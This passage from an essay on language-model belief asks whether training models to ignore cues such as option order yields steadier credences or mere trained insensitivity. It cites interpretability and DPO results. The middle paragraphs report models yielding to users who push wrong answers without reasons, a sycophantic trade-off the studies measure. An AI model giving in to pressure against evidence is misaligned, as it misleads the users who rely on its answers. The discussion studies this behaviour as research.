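That pattern fits trained insensitivity to the cue better than a steadier credence, since moving a sentence doesn't change what it says about the answer. Internal evidence also supports this interpretation. Before training, a small group of attention heads carried the cue's influence. After training, resetting those heads to their values without a cue corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The cue still influenced answers through the same heads, but training had weakened its effect.

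Training against one bias can also create another. After reinforcement learning, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. As with the base models discussed earlier, this preference for one label can look like resistance to cues. Gemma's resistance to cues placed after the options mostly disappeared under a stricter count that accounted for this preference.

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin treat this as a failure of selectivity, but I think it is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Only 20% of the suggestions in training were correct, about what random choice among four options would give, so a perfectly rational model would ignore them even when they were right. A better test would change the stated source of the suggestion, as Jhang did with anchors.

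Ma and colleagues come closer to this by giving models actual evidence. After a model's first answer, the user either pushed for a wrong answer without giving a reason or provided a reference note that supported the right one. The researchers used DPO to train models to keep correct answers under pressure. In three of the four models, this reduced yielding on all four datasets, but in 9 of those 12 model-dataset pairs, the model also became worse at correcting wrong answers from at least one form of the note. Some of these losses were tiny, but the largest was 53.7 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset where it yielded 32.9 points less often.

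The trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training cut Llama's yielding by 41.9 points and improved its use of evidence. Training on both goals together generally helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 cases. These experiments concern argument and pressure, so they don't show that learning to ignore option order makes a model less responsive to evidence.

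### When a habit counts as a stable belief

So far, we have treated trained insensitivity and a steadier credence as alternatives. A defender of trained models could object that part of having a stable belief is a habit of ignoring irrelevant features. A judge may have had to learn not to favour whichever witness spoke last, but we wouldn't say that this makes the stability of her verdicts merely apparent.

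Some accounts of belief support this. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) cites Schwitzgebel's behavioural criterion, on which a language model believes a claim if, among other things, it consistently affirms it when asked directly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a more demanding test. A single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's outputs, must predict its responses to new prompts. They found that it does so usefully for highly capable models. If a trained habit makes a single degree of belief predict more of what a model does, that is a reason to credit the model with a steadier belief, however the model acquired it.

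I find the objection convincing as a point about origins. It also fits the idea of resilience, which is always relative to a set of possible changes. If a model ignores cues placed before the options but follows cues placed after them, its credence is resilient only over a narrow set of changes. On this view, a steadier credence differs from trained insensitivity partly because it withstands a wider range of changes.

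But a habit of ignoring surface features has to do more than keep the printed answer the same. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) also tests whether changing one belief changes the others that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. Suppose a model always answers 78 to the question about Gandhi, wherever that option appears. If moving the option still changes the odds at which the model would bet on 78, or the birth year it calculates from his death in 1948, then training has stabilized the answer but not the belief behind it. If the bet and the birth year also stay the same, and a reliable biography can still change all three, there is little difference left between the trained habit and a belief.
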